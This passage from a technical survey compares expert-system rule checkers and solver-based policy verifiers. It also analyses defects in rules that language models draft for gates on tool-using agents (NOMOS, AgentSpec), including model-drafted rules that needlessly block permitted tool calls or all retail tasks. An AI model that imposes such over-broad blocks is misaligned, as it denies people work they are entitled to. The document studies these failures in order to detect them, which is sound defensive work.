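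Preece and Shinghal timed COVER on five systems, including DISPLAN, the NASA prototype and Bell Canada's fault-diagnosis system. The integrity and rule checks took seconds. The extension check took seconds or minutes on four of the systems and hours on Bell Canada's. None came close to the theoretical worst case, mainly because their chains of inference were short. Preece and Shinghal suspected the same was true of most working systems, in which case faster algorithms for the extension check would benefit only a few.

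Short chains don't make gaps easier to find, because the number of input cases depends on the parameters. To check fewer cases, COVER combines only parameters that already appear together in a rule or a chain. It starts with the smallest combinations, and when it finds a combination that no rule covers, it skips any larger ones that contain it. For the rule base with 2.8 trillion cases, COVER generated only 168,000 combinations.

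These shortcuts can make COVER miss a gap that involves two parameters if no rule connects them. They can also make its reports too brief. On the shop's rules, this method would report four cases, "not recent", "not verified", "opened" and "no fraud flag", because no rule uses any of these facts. The actual gap is unflagged orders that are too old or come from an unverified customer. A verified customer who bought an item recently gets a refund under R1 even if it has been opened, so "opened" is not a gap in itself.

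### The checks as questions for a solver

A solver can describe that gap exactly without listing the cases. The checks become questions about whether certain conditions can be true together:

- A rule is dead if no allowed input makes its condition true.
- Two rules conflict if their outcomes are incompatible and both conditions can be true at once.
- One rule subsumes another with the same outcome if the second rule's condition can't be true without the first's.
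- There is a gap if the conditions of all the rules can be false together.

Write A for the statement that an input is allowed, and C1, C2 and C3 for the conditions of R1, R2 and R3. For the shop's repaired rules, the questions and answers are:

| Question | What the solver tries to satisfy | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is R1 dead? | A and C1 | Satisfiable, so R1 can fire |
| Do R1 and R3 conflict? | A and C1 and C3 | Satisfiable by a recent, verified order with a fraud flag, so they conflict |
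| Does R1 subsume R2? | A and C2 and not C1 | Unsatisfiable, so R1 subsumes R2 |
| Is there a gap? | A and not C1 and not C2 and not C3 | Satisfiable by an old order with no fraud flag, so there is a gap |

The solver's answers to the same questions show that R2 and R3 can also fire and that they conflict over unopened items. They also show that R2 doesn't subsume R1, because a recent, verified order for an opened item satisfies C1 but not C2. The solver's examples serve as witnesses to these results.

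A group of rules can also subsume another rule. Suppose one rule refunds verified customers, a second refunds anyone whose item is opened, and a third refunds anyone whose item is unopened. Neither of the last two subsumes the first on its own, but together they do, so the first is redundant. A solver can detect this by showing that the first rule's condition cannot be true while the conditions of the other two are both false.

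A solver may still take exponential time in the worst case, but it can rule out large groups of cases at once. Many solvers can also reason about numbers and text. For a rule such as "within the past 30 days", a table would need a separate value for every possible number of days, whereas a solver can work directly with the inequality "days ≤ 30".

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a verifier that works this way. It checks conditions written in the Common Expression Language, or CEL, which developers use, for instance, in rules that decide what may run on a cluster of servers. In one example, an engineer assumes that every request will use either a low port or a high one (a port is a number that identifies a service on a computer) and writes:

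port > 1024 or port ≤ 80

The verifier checks whether both parts can be false at once, the same check used to find gaps, and returns port 81 as a counterexample. Google presents the tool as a safeguard for policies written by AI agents, because an agent may write a policy that fits the existing tests but gets other inputs wrong.

### Circles and chains

Circularity needs a different method, because a solver does not detect it. R4 and R5 from the shop's first draft state that if the account is open then the identity is verified, and the reverse. Both statements are true if the account is open and the identity is verified, and also if neither is true. A solver could use the first case to conclude that R1 can fire, although no input can establish that the customer's identity is verified.

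A checker finds circles by building a graph of how the rules depend on each other. It draws a point for each rule, and an arrow from one rule to another if the second uses the first one's conclusion. It then searches for a path that leads back to its start, as CHECK does with its "then-if" table. COVER does this search during the integrity check, with little extra computation.

If there are no circles, the checker can unfold the chains by repeatedly replacing each intermediate conclusion with the conditions of the rules that lead to it, until only inputs are left. R7's condition, "under review", becomes "fraud flag", and the solver can then establish that R3 and R7 have equivalent conditions. Without this step, the solver would treat "under review" as a separate input. It might then return an order that has a fraud flag but isn't under review as proof that R3 is needed, although R6 makes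 such an order impossible. KB-Reducer's labels come from this kind of unfolding, which brings back the b^d growth in computation if the chains are long. Cedar avoids the problem because its policies test only the request and stored data, not each other's conclusions.

FORGE, the gate that tracks tainted messages, uses policies written in Datalog, a rule language from database research that allows recursion. According to Palumbo and colleagues, developers can check these policies before deployment for contradictions between "allow" and "deny" rules and for redundant or subsumed rules. They can also ask under what conditions the gate would block a sensitive action. Palumbo and colleagues warn that these analyses aren't always complete if a policy is fully recursive.

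The rule for tainted messages shows why. Unfolding it gives messages from an untrusted source, then messages that depend on those, and so on without end. The gate avoids this problem at run time because only finitely many messages exist at that moment, but a checker has to consider every history the agent could produce. It can search short histories for conflicts and run the policy on one of them to confirm whether the conflict is real, but this can't rule out a conflict that needs a longer history.

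### Comparing two versions of a policy

Solvers can also compare two sets of rules, which the expert-system checkers described here were not designed to do. The solver searches for an input that one set allows and the other blocks. If no such input exists, the two sets are equivalent.

Google's example is a rule that allows ports 80 and 443, but only in production, the environment that serves real users. An agent shortens it:

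- Original: (production and port = 80) or (production and port = 443)
- Shortened: production and port = 80 or port = 443

CEL evaluates "and" before "or", so the shortened rule means "(production and port = 80) or port = 443". The verifier reports that the two versions differ and gives a request for port 443 outside production as an example. Putting parentheses around the two port conditions fixes the rule. A test suite would have missed the mistake unless it included a request for port 443 outside production.

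AWS released Cedar Analysis, its tool for Cedar policies, in June 2025. It compares an old and a new version by checking whether either allows anything that the other blocks. If neither does, the versions are equivalent. If only the new version does, it is more permissive, and if only the old version does, the new one is less permissive. If both do, the tool labels them incomparable. In the photo-sharing example, it reported that the new version was less permissive, because owners could no longer see their private photos. AWS then replaced the separate prohibition with an exception inside the permission for public photos, and the tool confirmed that the result was equivalent to the original.

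These comparisons depend on a correct translation from Cedar into logic. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes how AWS proved the translation correct in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The proofs exposed subtle bugs in the translation during development. They also cover five analyses built on it, which check whether a policy set denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one set allows everything another does, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets never allow the same request. Building and proving the framework took about 660 hours, roughly three-quarters of it spent on the proofs. Adding the five analyses then took one working day.

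A proof of this kind must also cover the witnesses, which are the examples a solver returns to demonstrate a fault. Cedar lets developers put items into categories, and categories into larger ones. A solver may return an example in which a category contains itself, which Cedar doesn't allow. The framework therefore turns the example into data that could exist, and Torlak proved that the repaired example still demonstrates the fault.

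The checks are fast on small policy sets. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications with 2 to 15 policies each. The median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the slowest application took 7 seconds for 448 queries. The tool found possible mistakes in three of the eight applications, even though Cedar's own developers had published them.

Google's verifier can also compare a policy with a separately written requirement. In one example, the policy must reject any request that has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator. The policy checks for approval and administrators, but an earlier rule admits every privileged program into production, and the verifier finds a request that gets through under that rule without approval. The policy contains no conflict in the usual sense, since it applies the earlier rule first. The verifier could find this fault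 only because someone had written down the requirement.

### What "no false positives" means

AWS and Google both say their tools produce no false positives. In AWS's terms, an analysis is sound if any property it confirms holds in every possible case, and complete if every violation it reports can occur. Torlak proved that the five Cedar analyses are sound and complete, assuming the solver works correctly. Zelkova, AWS's older analyser for the permissions on its cloud services, is sound but not complete, so it can report violations that could never occur.

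Boeing's checker had neither guarantee. It used a logic in which no program can settle every question about equations, so Williamson and Dahl relied on quick rules of thumb. If the checker couldn't tell that a set of conditions was impossible, it treated the set as possible, so it sometimes reported conflicts that could never happen. AWS avoided this by designing Cedar so that a solver can always settle the questions involved in Cedar's analyses.

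CEL is harder to analyse because developers can add their own functions. If a rule calls a company's function for recognising trusted suppliers and the verifier has no description of that function, the solver might assume that it accepts a supplier it would actually reject, and report a violation based on that assumption. Google's verifier marks such a result "inconclusive". The developer can then investigate or test the function, and a false alarm doesn't stop the automated checks that run before each release.

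A reported violation is a bug only if the rule's result differs from what was intended. Google calls every violation its tool reports a "100% real, reproducible bug", but the tool establishes only that the rule gives the stated result for the stated input. The engineer's condition doesn't cover port 81, for example, but the company may want to block that port. Likewise, a solver can prove that R1 and R3 both apply to a flagged order, but this is no mistake if the shop wants the denial to take priority.

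A clean result has the same limitation. The bank's rule was supposed to limit refunds to $2,500, but it limits them to $25 because the tool counts in cents. If an agent tidies up the rule without changing the limit, the verifier will correctly report that the old and new versions are equivalent.

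## What tests on real expert systems showed

A checker is worth running if it finds errors that people would otherwise miss, without also reporting too many harmless problems. Few researchers have measured this. When writing *Building the Right System Right*, Preece knew of only five studies of how well checking methods worked on expert systems, all from the 1990s.

### How to measure a checker

To measure what share of errors a checker finds, researchers need to know how many errors there are. Nobody knows this for a working system, so they often use fault seeding. They plant known errors in a copy of a rule set they believe to be correct, then run the checker on the copy. Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang call the planted errors "mutants" in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*. Mutants that a method detects are "killed", and the rest are "live".

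Suppose the shop plants ten errors in its refund rules. A static checker, which examines rules without running them, makes six reports. Four point to planted errors and two to harmless patterns. The shop also runs test cases, which reveal five of the ten errors, including two that the checker found. Researchers would describe these results with three measures:

- The detection rate is the share of planted errors that a method finds, which is 40 percent for the checker and 50 percent for the tests.
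- A false alarm is a report that doesn't correspond to an error. The checker raised two.
- The overlap is the share of detected errors that more than one method found. Together the methods found 4 + 5 − 2 = 7 errors, so the overlap is 2/7, or 29 percent.

If the overlap is low, each method finds errors that the other misses. The shop would find 70 percent of the planted errors by using both.

A detection rate is informative only if the planted errors resemble the ones people actually make. If all the planted errors were misspelt names, a program that compares names would score 100 percent, however bad it was at finding other errors.

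### What a checker found in finished systems

Preece and Shinghal planted no errors in their study at Concordia University in Canada. They ran COVER on five systems that the developers had already tested and delivered. Three were in use: DISPLAN, Bell Canada's fault-diagnosis system, and TAPES, which recommended products for a maker of adhesive tapes. The other two were demonstrations, namely NASA's prototype and NEURON, a program for neurological diagnosis built at Concordia. Preece later listed the anomalies COVER found in four of them:

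| System | Size (rules and similar objects) | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA prototype | 170 | 10 | – | – | – |
| TAPES | 230 | 5 | 4 | – | 16 |
| DISPLAN | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| Bell Canada | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | – | – |

A dash normally means that COVER found none. The dash for gaps in Bell Canada's system can't mean that, because Preece and Shinghal describe one such gap, a harmless case in which a technician replaces a fuse that hasn't blown.

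DISPLAN was less than half the size of Bell Canada's system but had 66 of the 118 anomalies in the table. Preece and Shinghal point out that it was the only one of the five systems that made much use of variables, which let a single rule cover every service or every category of assessment. Someone writing such a rule has more chances to include a case they didn't have in mind.

COVER found real errors in every system, including some that Preece considered potentially serious. Testing had missed these errors, although the developers had typically run large numbers of real and invented test cases before delivery. The detection rate is unknown because nobody knew how many errors the systems contained.

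Some anomalies were much better signs of an error than others. Preece and Shinghal thought the most useful were those that COVER's integrity check finds, such as conditions that nothing can supply, conclusions that nothing uses, and unused inputs. They were common, they usually pointed to an error, and COVER found them in seconds. Three other kinds of report were mostly noise:

- subsumed rules, where the inference engine was sure to use the more specific rule first, as with Bell Canada's warning lamps
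- circles that the designers had built on purpose to represent reasoning that loops
- gaps where the program was supposed to do nothing

In each case, the developers knew something that the rules didn't state. A checker for another language may produce less of this noise. In Cedar, for example, rule order has no effect, so it can't be the reason for keeping a permission that another one already covers.

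Rushby and Crow, at the research institute SRI, also looked for real errors instead of planting them. They chose the NASA prototype partly because its developers had never tested it exhaustively, so it probably still contained errors. They used both static analysis and testing, but Preece didn't consider their results reliable evidence about either method, because Rushby and Crow couldn't control which errors were present.

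The prototype was also unusually simple. Of its 104 rules, 73 record which thrusters should fire in which situation, information that would fit in a table. Rushby and Crow concluded that it was an ordinary step-by-step program written in the form of rules. Their results may therefore have little bearing on expert systems with long chains of inference. They may be more relevant to gates for AI agents, because policies in languages such as Cedar have no such chains.

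### Reading the rules with and without a tool

In a 1991 survey, Daniel O'Leary found that business developers most often checked their systems by reading the rules. Tsai and colleagues combine his results with those of another 1991 survey. Experts in the subject had checked the rules in 59 percent of cases, and 52 percent of the systems had no documented requirements, which may leave an expert's memory as the only record of what a system was meant to do.

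Miller, Hayes and Mirsky, at the US contractor SAIC, measured how much a tool helps people who read rules. Their three-day experiment, described in *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, involved 20 people from nuclear utilities, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training centre and several other organisations. Ten checked a program that tracked emergency procedures at one type of reactor, and ten checked a program that assessed safety at another type. Miller and colleagues had planted errors in both.

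All participants learned four methods and used them in turn. With some methods, they traced each requirement to the rules that were supposed to meet it, and with others, they searched the rules directly for errors. In each group of ten, five people worked by hand and five also received the output of automated tools.

Preece reports that the participants with tools found almost twice as many errors as those working by hand, in 18 percent less time and with half as many false alarms. They found 59 percent of the planted errors with VERITE, an extended version of COVER, and 69 percent with MetaCheck. By these figures, people working by hand found only about a third of the errors, even though they had training and knew the subject.

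MetaCheck was a simulation by Miller and colleagues of what a better version of VERITE might report if it had more engineering information about the two systems. Its higher score suggests that a checker works better when it has more facts about the subject, such as the impermissible sets that developers declare, but a real program might not have done as well. The groups were also small, and the experiment didn't compare the tools with running test cases.

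### Static checks compared with testing

Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai made that comparison at the University of Minnesota in *Comparative evaluation of expert system testing methods*. They planted errors in MAPS, a 41-rule system that diagnosed problems in computer chip manufacturing. Its rules followed the reasoning of a specialist with 12 years' experience in the field, and it outperformed a second specialist with seven.

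Kirani and colleagues introduced errors at three stages, as if someone had made a mistake in the specification, in the design or in the final code. They then tried a static checker and two kinds of testing. In structure-based testing, people choose test cases that exercise each part of the program. In function-based testing, they choose cases according to what the program is supposed to do, without looking at how it works. The detection rates were:

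| Where the error was introduced | Function-based testing | Structure-based testing | Static checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 75% | 54% | 38% |
| Design | 92% | 68% | 27% |
| Code | 62% | 74% | 19% |

Testing did better at every stage. In *An Analysis of Output-Based Partition Testing for Heuristic Classification Expert Systems*, Zualkernan and Lin (1993) took the Minnesota group's results to suggest that conventional testing was "much more effective" than checking rules for consistency and completeness.

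This seems to contradict the Concordia study, in which COVER found errors in every system. Preece gives two reasons for the difference. The Minnesota checker could only compare pairs of rules for conflict and redundancy, whereas COVER also follows chains of rules and checks for gaps. MAPS was also so small that people could have tested it on every possible input, which is rarely feasible for an industrial system.

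Kirani and colleagues measured the share of all planted errors that each method found, while Preece and Shinghal counted the errors that remained after testing. A checker that finds only a quarter of all errors can still find some that the testers missed. Kirani's results can't show whether this happened, because they don't include the overlap between the errors each method found.

A later study at the University of Savoie in France did measure the overlap. It used GIBUS, a system of 207 rules that monitored satellite batteries for the European Space Agency. Discharging a battery too far wears it out sooner, and in extreme cases can produce hydrogen and destroy the satellite. Several people experienced in debugging expert systems each planted about 25 errors in a separate copy of GIBUS, for a total of 77. They chose the errors without considering what the tools could detect.

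Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, then ran three tools on each copy. SACCO looked for conflicts, redundancy, circles and badly formed rules. COCTO looked for missing knowledge, for example a fact that some rule should have concluded but none did. SYCOJET generated test cases that would exercise a chosen share of the rules. Adding up the results for the three copies gives:

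| Tool | Errors found, out of 77 | Errors no other tool found | Time people spent on the results, per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACCO | 30 (39%) | 8 | 2 hours |
| COCTO | 26 (34%) | 13 | 4 hours |
| SYCOJET | 25 (32%) | 10 | 2 days |
| All three | 55 (71%) | – | – |

Together, the tools found 62 percent of the errors in the worst copy and 85 percent in the best. Of the 55 errors they found, 31 were found by only one tool, 22 by two tools and 2 by all three, so 24 (44 percent) were found by more than one tool.

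In a later summary of this study, Preece gives the overlap as less than 29 percent of the detected errors, which doesn't match the original tables. The lower figure may come from dividing the 22 errors that exactly two tools found by all 77 planted errors. Even with the higher figure, a developer using only one tool would have missed at least 25 errors that another tool could find.

SACCO's 39 percent is hardly better than the Minnesota checker's best result of 38 percent. The results differ most for testing, with 32 percent in Savoie and between 54 and 92 percent in Minnesota. GIBUS was too large to test exhaustively. SYCOJET's largest set contained 38 test cases and was expected to exercise 46 percent of the rules. Generating it took 17.5 hours on an old workstation, after 19.5 hours of preparation. The size of the system therefore seems to explain much of the difference, though Preece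 and colleagues didn't think it could explain it all.

Extra test cases didn't always help either. In one copy of GIBUS, the set of 38 cases revealed fewer errors than a set of 29.

### Which errors the tools missed

In the Savoie study, the kind of error made a large difference:

| Planted error | Number planted | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to the wrong object or class | 13 | 13 |
| Wrong value in words, such as "off" for "on" | 14 | 13 |
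| Reference to the wrong attribute | 12 | 10 |
| Missing rule | 6 | 5 |
| Missing, added or wrong condition | 13 | 8 |
| Typing or editing slip | 7 | 4 |
| Missing conclusion | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 1 |

Only COCTO found any of the missing rules. SACCO had nothing to examine where a rule was absent, and none of the test cases revealed a deletion.

Wrong numbers in rules were the hardest errors to find. Neither static checker could detect them, because a rule with the wrong limit can be consistent with the other rules. SYCOJET could generate test cases at the limits of each value's range, but Preece and colleagues used only its random values. The errors in refund rules described earlier are of this kind. A rule that permits refunds under $500 instead of up to $500 gives the wrong answer for only one amount, so random tests would almost certainly miss the error. A test at exactly $500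 would reveal it to anyone who knew what the company wanted.

The researchers could compare each faulty copy with the original GIBUS, an advantage that the author of a new specification lacks. They treated any anomaly that also appeared in the original as harmless, and used the original's output as the correct answer to each test. They also used the original to specify for COCTO which attributes should be inputs, final outcomes or intermediate steps. They relied on the original to locate symptoms, but never looked at it when they traced a symptom to its cause.

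Normally, an expert would have to supply this information, and the figures for working time don't include the time this takes. In an earlier project, interviews of about four hours each with two experts on GIBUS revealed little about which combinations of facts were impossible, partly because the experts no longer remembered the details. Preece and colleagues therefore used only the SACCO checks that depended least on such knowledge.

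### Rules that keep changing

A correct rule set can acquire errors as people change it. DISPLAN's developers left the redundant rule about lucid patients in place when they added newer rules. Preece and Shinghal took this as a sign that checkers are especially valuable when people maintain or extend a system. The old rule agreed with the new ones, so it did no immediate harm. But if someone had later decided that lucid patients needed an assessment and changed only the newer rules, the old one would still have reported that these patients had no problem.

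XCON, the program that Digital Equipment used to configure its computers, grew from 200 rules in 1979 to 17,000 in 1989, according to Tsai and colleagues. A check that looks at each rule once would take 85 times as long after that growth, but one that compares every pair of rules would take more than 7,000 times as long, because the number of pairs rose from 19,900 to about 144 million.

XCON's requirements also kept changing. Tsai and colleagues explain that this makes a system harder to check, because a new requirement can mean changing the design, the rules and the test cases. They recommend regression testing, in which developers rerun old test cases after each change to check that what worked before still works. If there are too many cases to rerun, developers can choose those that involve the changed rules, as long as they have a record of which test cases depend on which rules.

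### A proposal for better evidence

Preece called the evidence from all five studies "sparse". It gave some support for combining methods, and no method had proved so weak that developers should abandon it. But he considered the results almost impossible to combine, because each study used a different static checker and the systems and planted errors also differed. Even the Savoie study, which he thought offered the best evidence for combining methods, used only three faulty copies of one system. None of the studies measured how well formal proofs work, and nearly all the systems consisted of rules.

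Preece proposed a much larger study in four steps:

1. List the types of system that need checking, and create examples of each at every stage of development, from the first model of the subject to the finished program.
2. Define a standard version of each checking method.
3. Describe the kinds of error that occur in real projects.
4. Plant such errors in the examples, ideally by program, and apply every method to every faulty copy. Repeat this until there are enough results for statistical conclusions.

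He expected the first and third steps to be especially hard, because new kinds of system kept appearing and developers don't like to advertise their failures.

Language models make part of the first step easier. A model can draft hundreds of rule sets in several languages from one written policy, whereas researchers in the 1990s had to find developers willing to share a system. The second step doesn't depend on who drafts the rules, but it is now easier for static checks because a solver can apply an exact definition of each anomaly.

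Much of the fourth step can also run automatically. A program can change a limit, delete a condition or turn a permission into a prohibition. A solver can then compare the result with the original and discard any change that doesn't affect the outcome. Otherwise, some of the planted "errors" would be harmless, and a checker that correctly accepted them would appear to have missed errors.

The third step is only partly easier. Researchers can collect mistakes from a model's drafts without asking a company to admit to a failure, but the collection may become outdated when a new model makes different mistakes. Someone who knows the intent also has to decide which parts of each draft are wrong. Before anyone plants errors, someone with the same knowledge has to confirm that the original rule set is correct. The Savoie researchers could skip this work because other people had already validated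 GIBUS.

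## Defects in rules that language models draft for tool-using agents

Yu and colleagues counted the defects in a language model's drafts while building NOMOS, their program for turning a written policy into rules for a gate. They knew of no earlier work that had measured how often each kind of defect occurs.

The two main policies, one for an airline and one for a retailer, come from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and can look up or change their records. The agent solves a task if it leaves the database in the right state.

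### How NOMOS drafts rules

Each NOMOS rule consists of a condition, the tools it guards and the policy sentence it came from. A prohibition blocks its tools while the condition holds, and a precondition blocks them until the condition holds. The two types behave differently when a fact is missing. If the gate has no record that a customer agreed to a booking, a precondition requiring agreement blocks the booking. If the gate has no record of whether a flight has left, a prohibition on changing departed flights allows the change.

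Someone first prepares a vocabulary of named conditions (34 for three τ²-bench domains), so the model doesn't invent them, and writes a short program to evaluate each one. They also prepare two tables. One lists the tools that can clear each condition, meaning remove the obstacle it describes. For example, finding a customer's record by email clears the condition "user not authenticated". The other lists the arguments (values an agent passes to a tool, such as a reservation number) that each condition uses.

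NOMOS then works in four passes:

1. It splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to conditions and tools. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. A checking program repairs or rejects each candidate rule. NOMOS then merges duplicates and keeps what most of the five runs agree on.
4. It writes out the remaining rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

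Only the second pass uses a language model, here gemma-4-26B, which a company can run on its own computers. The model may only state when to block a call, and NOMOS derives the type of rule from that. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules more freely, and some were inverted, blocking the case the policy permits. Yu and colleagues report that inverted rules disappeared once they restricted the model to the vocabulary.

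### The check, line by line

The checking program never looks at the policy. It uses the candidate rule, the vocabulary, the two tables and the tool schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of each tool's name and arguments. Write T for the set of tools a rule guards, S for all tools in the domain, and W for those that change records. The program does the following:

1. If the condition isn't in the vocabulary, reject the rule.
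2. Look up whether the condition makes the rule a prohibition or a precondition.
3. If the table lists tools that clear the condition, but none of them is in S, reject the rule. Nothing could ever clear it.
4. Remove from T any tool that isn't in S. If the rule has a wildcard, which stands for "all tools", keep it only for conditions that apply to every tool.
5. If the condition is about the customer's confirmation, remove from T any tool that isn't in W.
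6. If the condition reads arguments, remove from T any tool that accepts none of them.
7. Remove from T any tool that clears the condition.
8. If T is now empty, reject the rule.
9. Otherwise, pass the rule on to the vote.

The retailer's policy requires the agent to begin each conversation by finding the customer's ID, either by email or by name and zip code. The model drafted a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two that find the ID, so no agent could have completed any retail task. The rule passes steps 1 and 3 because its condition is in the vocabulary and both tools exist. Step 7 is therefore needed to remove the two tools from T. The final rule guards ten others, such as those for cancelling an order or reading a customer's details.

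The same requirement fails at step 3 in the airline domain, because the airline has no tool for authenticating anyone.

### How many candidates were defective

The model produced 79 candidates from the airline's policy and 53 from the retailer's:

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 79 | 53 |
| Rule blocks a tool that clears its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| Rule demands confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
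| Condition reads an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can clear the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Wildcard too broad | 11 | 2 |
| All structural defects | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |
| Rejected by the vote | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

The last three rows don't account for the rejected defects, and some defective candidates appear twice in the table because NOMOS repaired them and let them continue. No candidate named a tool that didn't exist, so a reader skimming the draft would have had little reason to stop at a defective rule.

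The percentages are based on the number of candidates, so a mistake that the model makes in all five runs over a policy counts five times. For instance, five of the airline's eight argument errors attached the same clause about travel insurance to the same tool for changing flights. The number of different mistakes was therefore much smaller than 36, and two policies are too few to estimate how often such mistakes occur in general.

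Yu and colleagues tested the effect of removing the checks by drawing a new pool of 69 airline and 46 retail candidate rules and processing it repeatedly, each time with different checks turned off. They called a rule inoperable if it blocked the only tools that could clear it, if no tool could clear it, or if it read an argument its tool lacked.

| Checks | Airline: inoperable rules | Retail: inoperable rules |
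|---|---|---|
| All on | 0 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Without step 7 (tools that clear the condition) | 0 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Without step 6 (arguments) | 3 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Without step 3 (conditions nothing can clear) | 1 of 9 | 0 of 4 |
| All off | 8 of 14 | 3 of 5 |

The zeros in the top row are expected because the definition of "inoperable" covers the same three faults that steps 3, 6 and 7 remove. The bottom row shows that, without any checks, most of the rules in both domains could not have worked. With only step 5 turned off, no rules were inoperable, but the airline's agent would have needed the customer's approval to use eight read-only tools, even to check a flight's status.

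Yu and colleagues also ran an agent with and without the checked rules, and used separate, hand-written rules to judge which of its database changes broke the policy. With the checked rules, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent on airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent on retail tasks. The agent solved 47.6 percent of airline tasks on a single attempt with the checked rules and 39.2 percent without them. That difference could be due to chance, but the improvement was statistically significant when the agent had to solve a task on every one of two, three or four attempts. Success on retail tasks hardly changed.

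These results show that the repaired rules were useful, but not how much the repairs contributed, because the experiment with the checks turned off examined the rules without running an agent under them.

### Which defects are old

Three of the five structural defects in the counts have close relatives among the anomalies of the 1990s, and so does a check that NOMOS makes across rules:

| Defect in a model's draft | Older anomaly |
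|---|---|
| Rule blocks a tool that clears its own condition | Circularity |
| No tool can clear the condition | Unfireable rule |
| Condition reads an argument the tool lacks | Unsatisfiable condition |
| Two rules require incompatible states for the same tool | Conflict |
| Wildcard too broad | None |
| Confirmation for read-only tools | None |
| Inverted rule | None |

The authentication rule has the same structure as R4 and R5 in the shop's first draft, where each rule supplied the other's condition. Written out in full, the circle is:

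- If the agent finds the customer's ID, the customer is authenticated.
- If the customer is authenticated, the agent may find the customer's ID.

The model's draft contained only the second statement. The first is a fact about the tools, which NOMOS gets from the table of tools that clear each condition. A checker such as COVER would have found no circularity in the draft unless someone had added that fact.

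A gate rule blocks certain tools until a condition is met, so if nothing can meet the condition, the tools stay blocked forever. For example, a rule that requires authentication before a call would permanently block that call at an airline with no way to authenticate customers. Read as a permission, "If the customer is authenticated, allow the call", this rule is equivalent to an expert-system rule that can never fire. An unfireable rule in an expert system usually has no effect, however, while this one disables the tools it controls.

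Preece and Shinghal call a condition unsatisfiable if it matches neither an input nor the conclusion of another rule. A tool's arguments are inputs to the gate, so a condition that reads a missing argument has the same kind of fault. In the 1980s, Lockheed's CHECK looked for a similar fault, which Preece and colleagues describe as a condition that needs a value nobody can obtain for the object in question.

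Two rules conflict if one lets a tool run only on pending orders and the other lets it run only on delivered orders. No order is both, so the tool can never run. NOMOS reports such pairs, and on retail this check changed which tools two of the rules guarded.

The older checkers had no equivalent checks for the other three defects. A wildcard rule can be consistent with every other rule and still apply to tools the policy never mentions. COVER found an overly general rule in DISPLAN, but only because that rule contradicted another. A rule that requires confirmation before reading a record also works as written. Detecting the error requires knowing which tools change records and that the policy's confirmation clause covers only those tools. An inverted rule looks normal unless someone compares it with the policy.

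NOMOS is weaker than its predecessors at detecting circular dependencies between rules. CHECK followed them through any number of rules, but NOMOS examines one rule at a time. For example, one rule might block order lookups until the agent has identified the customer, while another blocks identifying the customer until the agent has looked up an order. Each rule passes the check, but together they block both tools forever. Yu and colleagues built a two-rule file from their own vocabulary that deadlocks like this, and NOMOS loaded it without a warning.

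A checker could find such deadlocks from the information NOMOS already has. It would list the tools that no rule blocks, work out which conditions they can clear, add the tools this unblocks, and repeat until the list stops growing. Any tool not on the final list can never run.

NOMOS also does not check for gaps in its rules, and its gate allows any call that no rule blocks. The model extracted candidates from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses for which NOMOS had no rule. One clause concerned where refunds may go, and the other forbade exchanging an item for an identical one.

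### Replaying rules over past conversations

The telecom rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue passed every one of these static checks. Yu and colleagues caught it by replay. They took recorded conversations in which an agent had worked without the gate, kept those in which it had solved its task, and calculated for each rule and each tool it guards:

refusal rate = calls the rule would have refused / all calls to the tool

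A rule that prevents mistakes should refuse few of the calls in successful conversations. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, and about half of the successful conversations included such a request. The rule also guarded the tool for resuming a customer's phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The right repair was to stop the rule from guarding payment requests, because deleting it would also have removed a useful restriction on resuming lines. Replaying recorded calls needs no language model, and it shows exactly what the gate would have done at each call because the gate always gives the same answer to the same history.

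NOMOS flags a rule if it refuses at least 90 percent of calls to a particular tool. It flagged none of the airline or retail rules, but some came close. The airline rule requiring confirmation would have refused 5 of 6 bookings (83 percent) and 31 of 43 flight changes (72 percent). Yu and colleagues consider this rule correct. Its refusal rate is high mainly because the gate requires a new "yes" for every change, while the agent often made two changes after a single "yes". The faulty telecom rule's refusal rate was about 13 percentage points above the highest rate for a good rule, the 83 percent for bookings, which is based on six calls. Yu and colleagues chose the 90 percent limit with the telecom rule in mind, and that rule's fault is the only one replay has caught in their work.

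*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate with a much lower limit. A language model compiles the policy into yes-or-no questions about each call, and a second step drops any question that a judge model confidently answers with "violation" on more than 10 percent of a tool's logged calls. This step is meant to remove questions that are hard to answer from the available evidence, but an agent may also break a sound rule that often. A 10 percent limit on refusals would have removed the airline's confirmation rule, which accounted for 61 percent of the calls the gate blocked when the agent ran under it.

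Replaying successful conversations can only reveal rules that are too strict. A missing or overly weak rule refuses nothing in them, so the refusal rate looks perfect. Replay also requires recorded conversations, which a company won't have for a new agent or tool.

### Faults in other generated rules

NOMOS restricts its model by fixing the vocabulary in advance. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gave OpenAI's o1 model more freedom. AgentSpec is a language for rules that name a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response, such as stopping or asking the user. The model wrote both the rules and the Python code that evaluates their conditions.

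Wang and colleagues tested the generated rules on three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Rules | Risky scenarios | Share in which the rules worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 25 | 750 | 87.26% |
| Robot handling household objects | 10 | 250 | 95.56% |
| Self-driving car | 6 | 8 | 62.5% |

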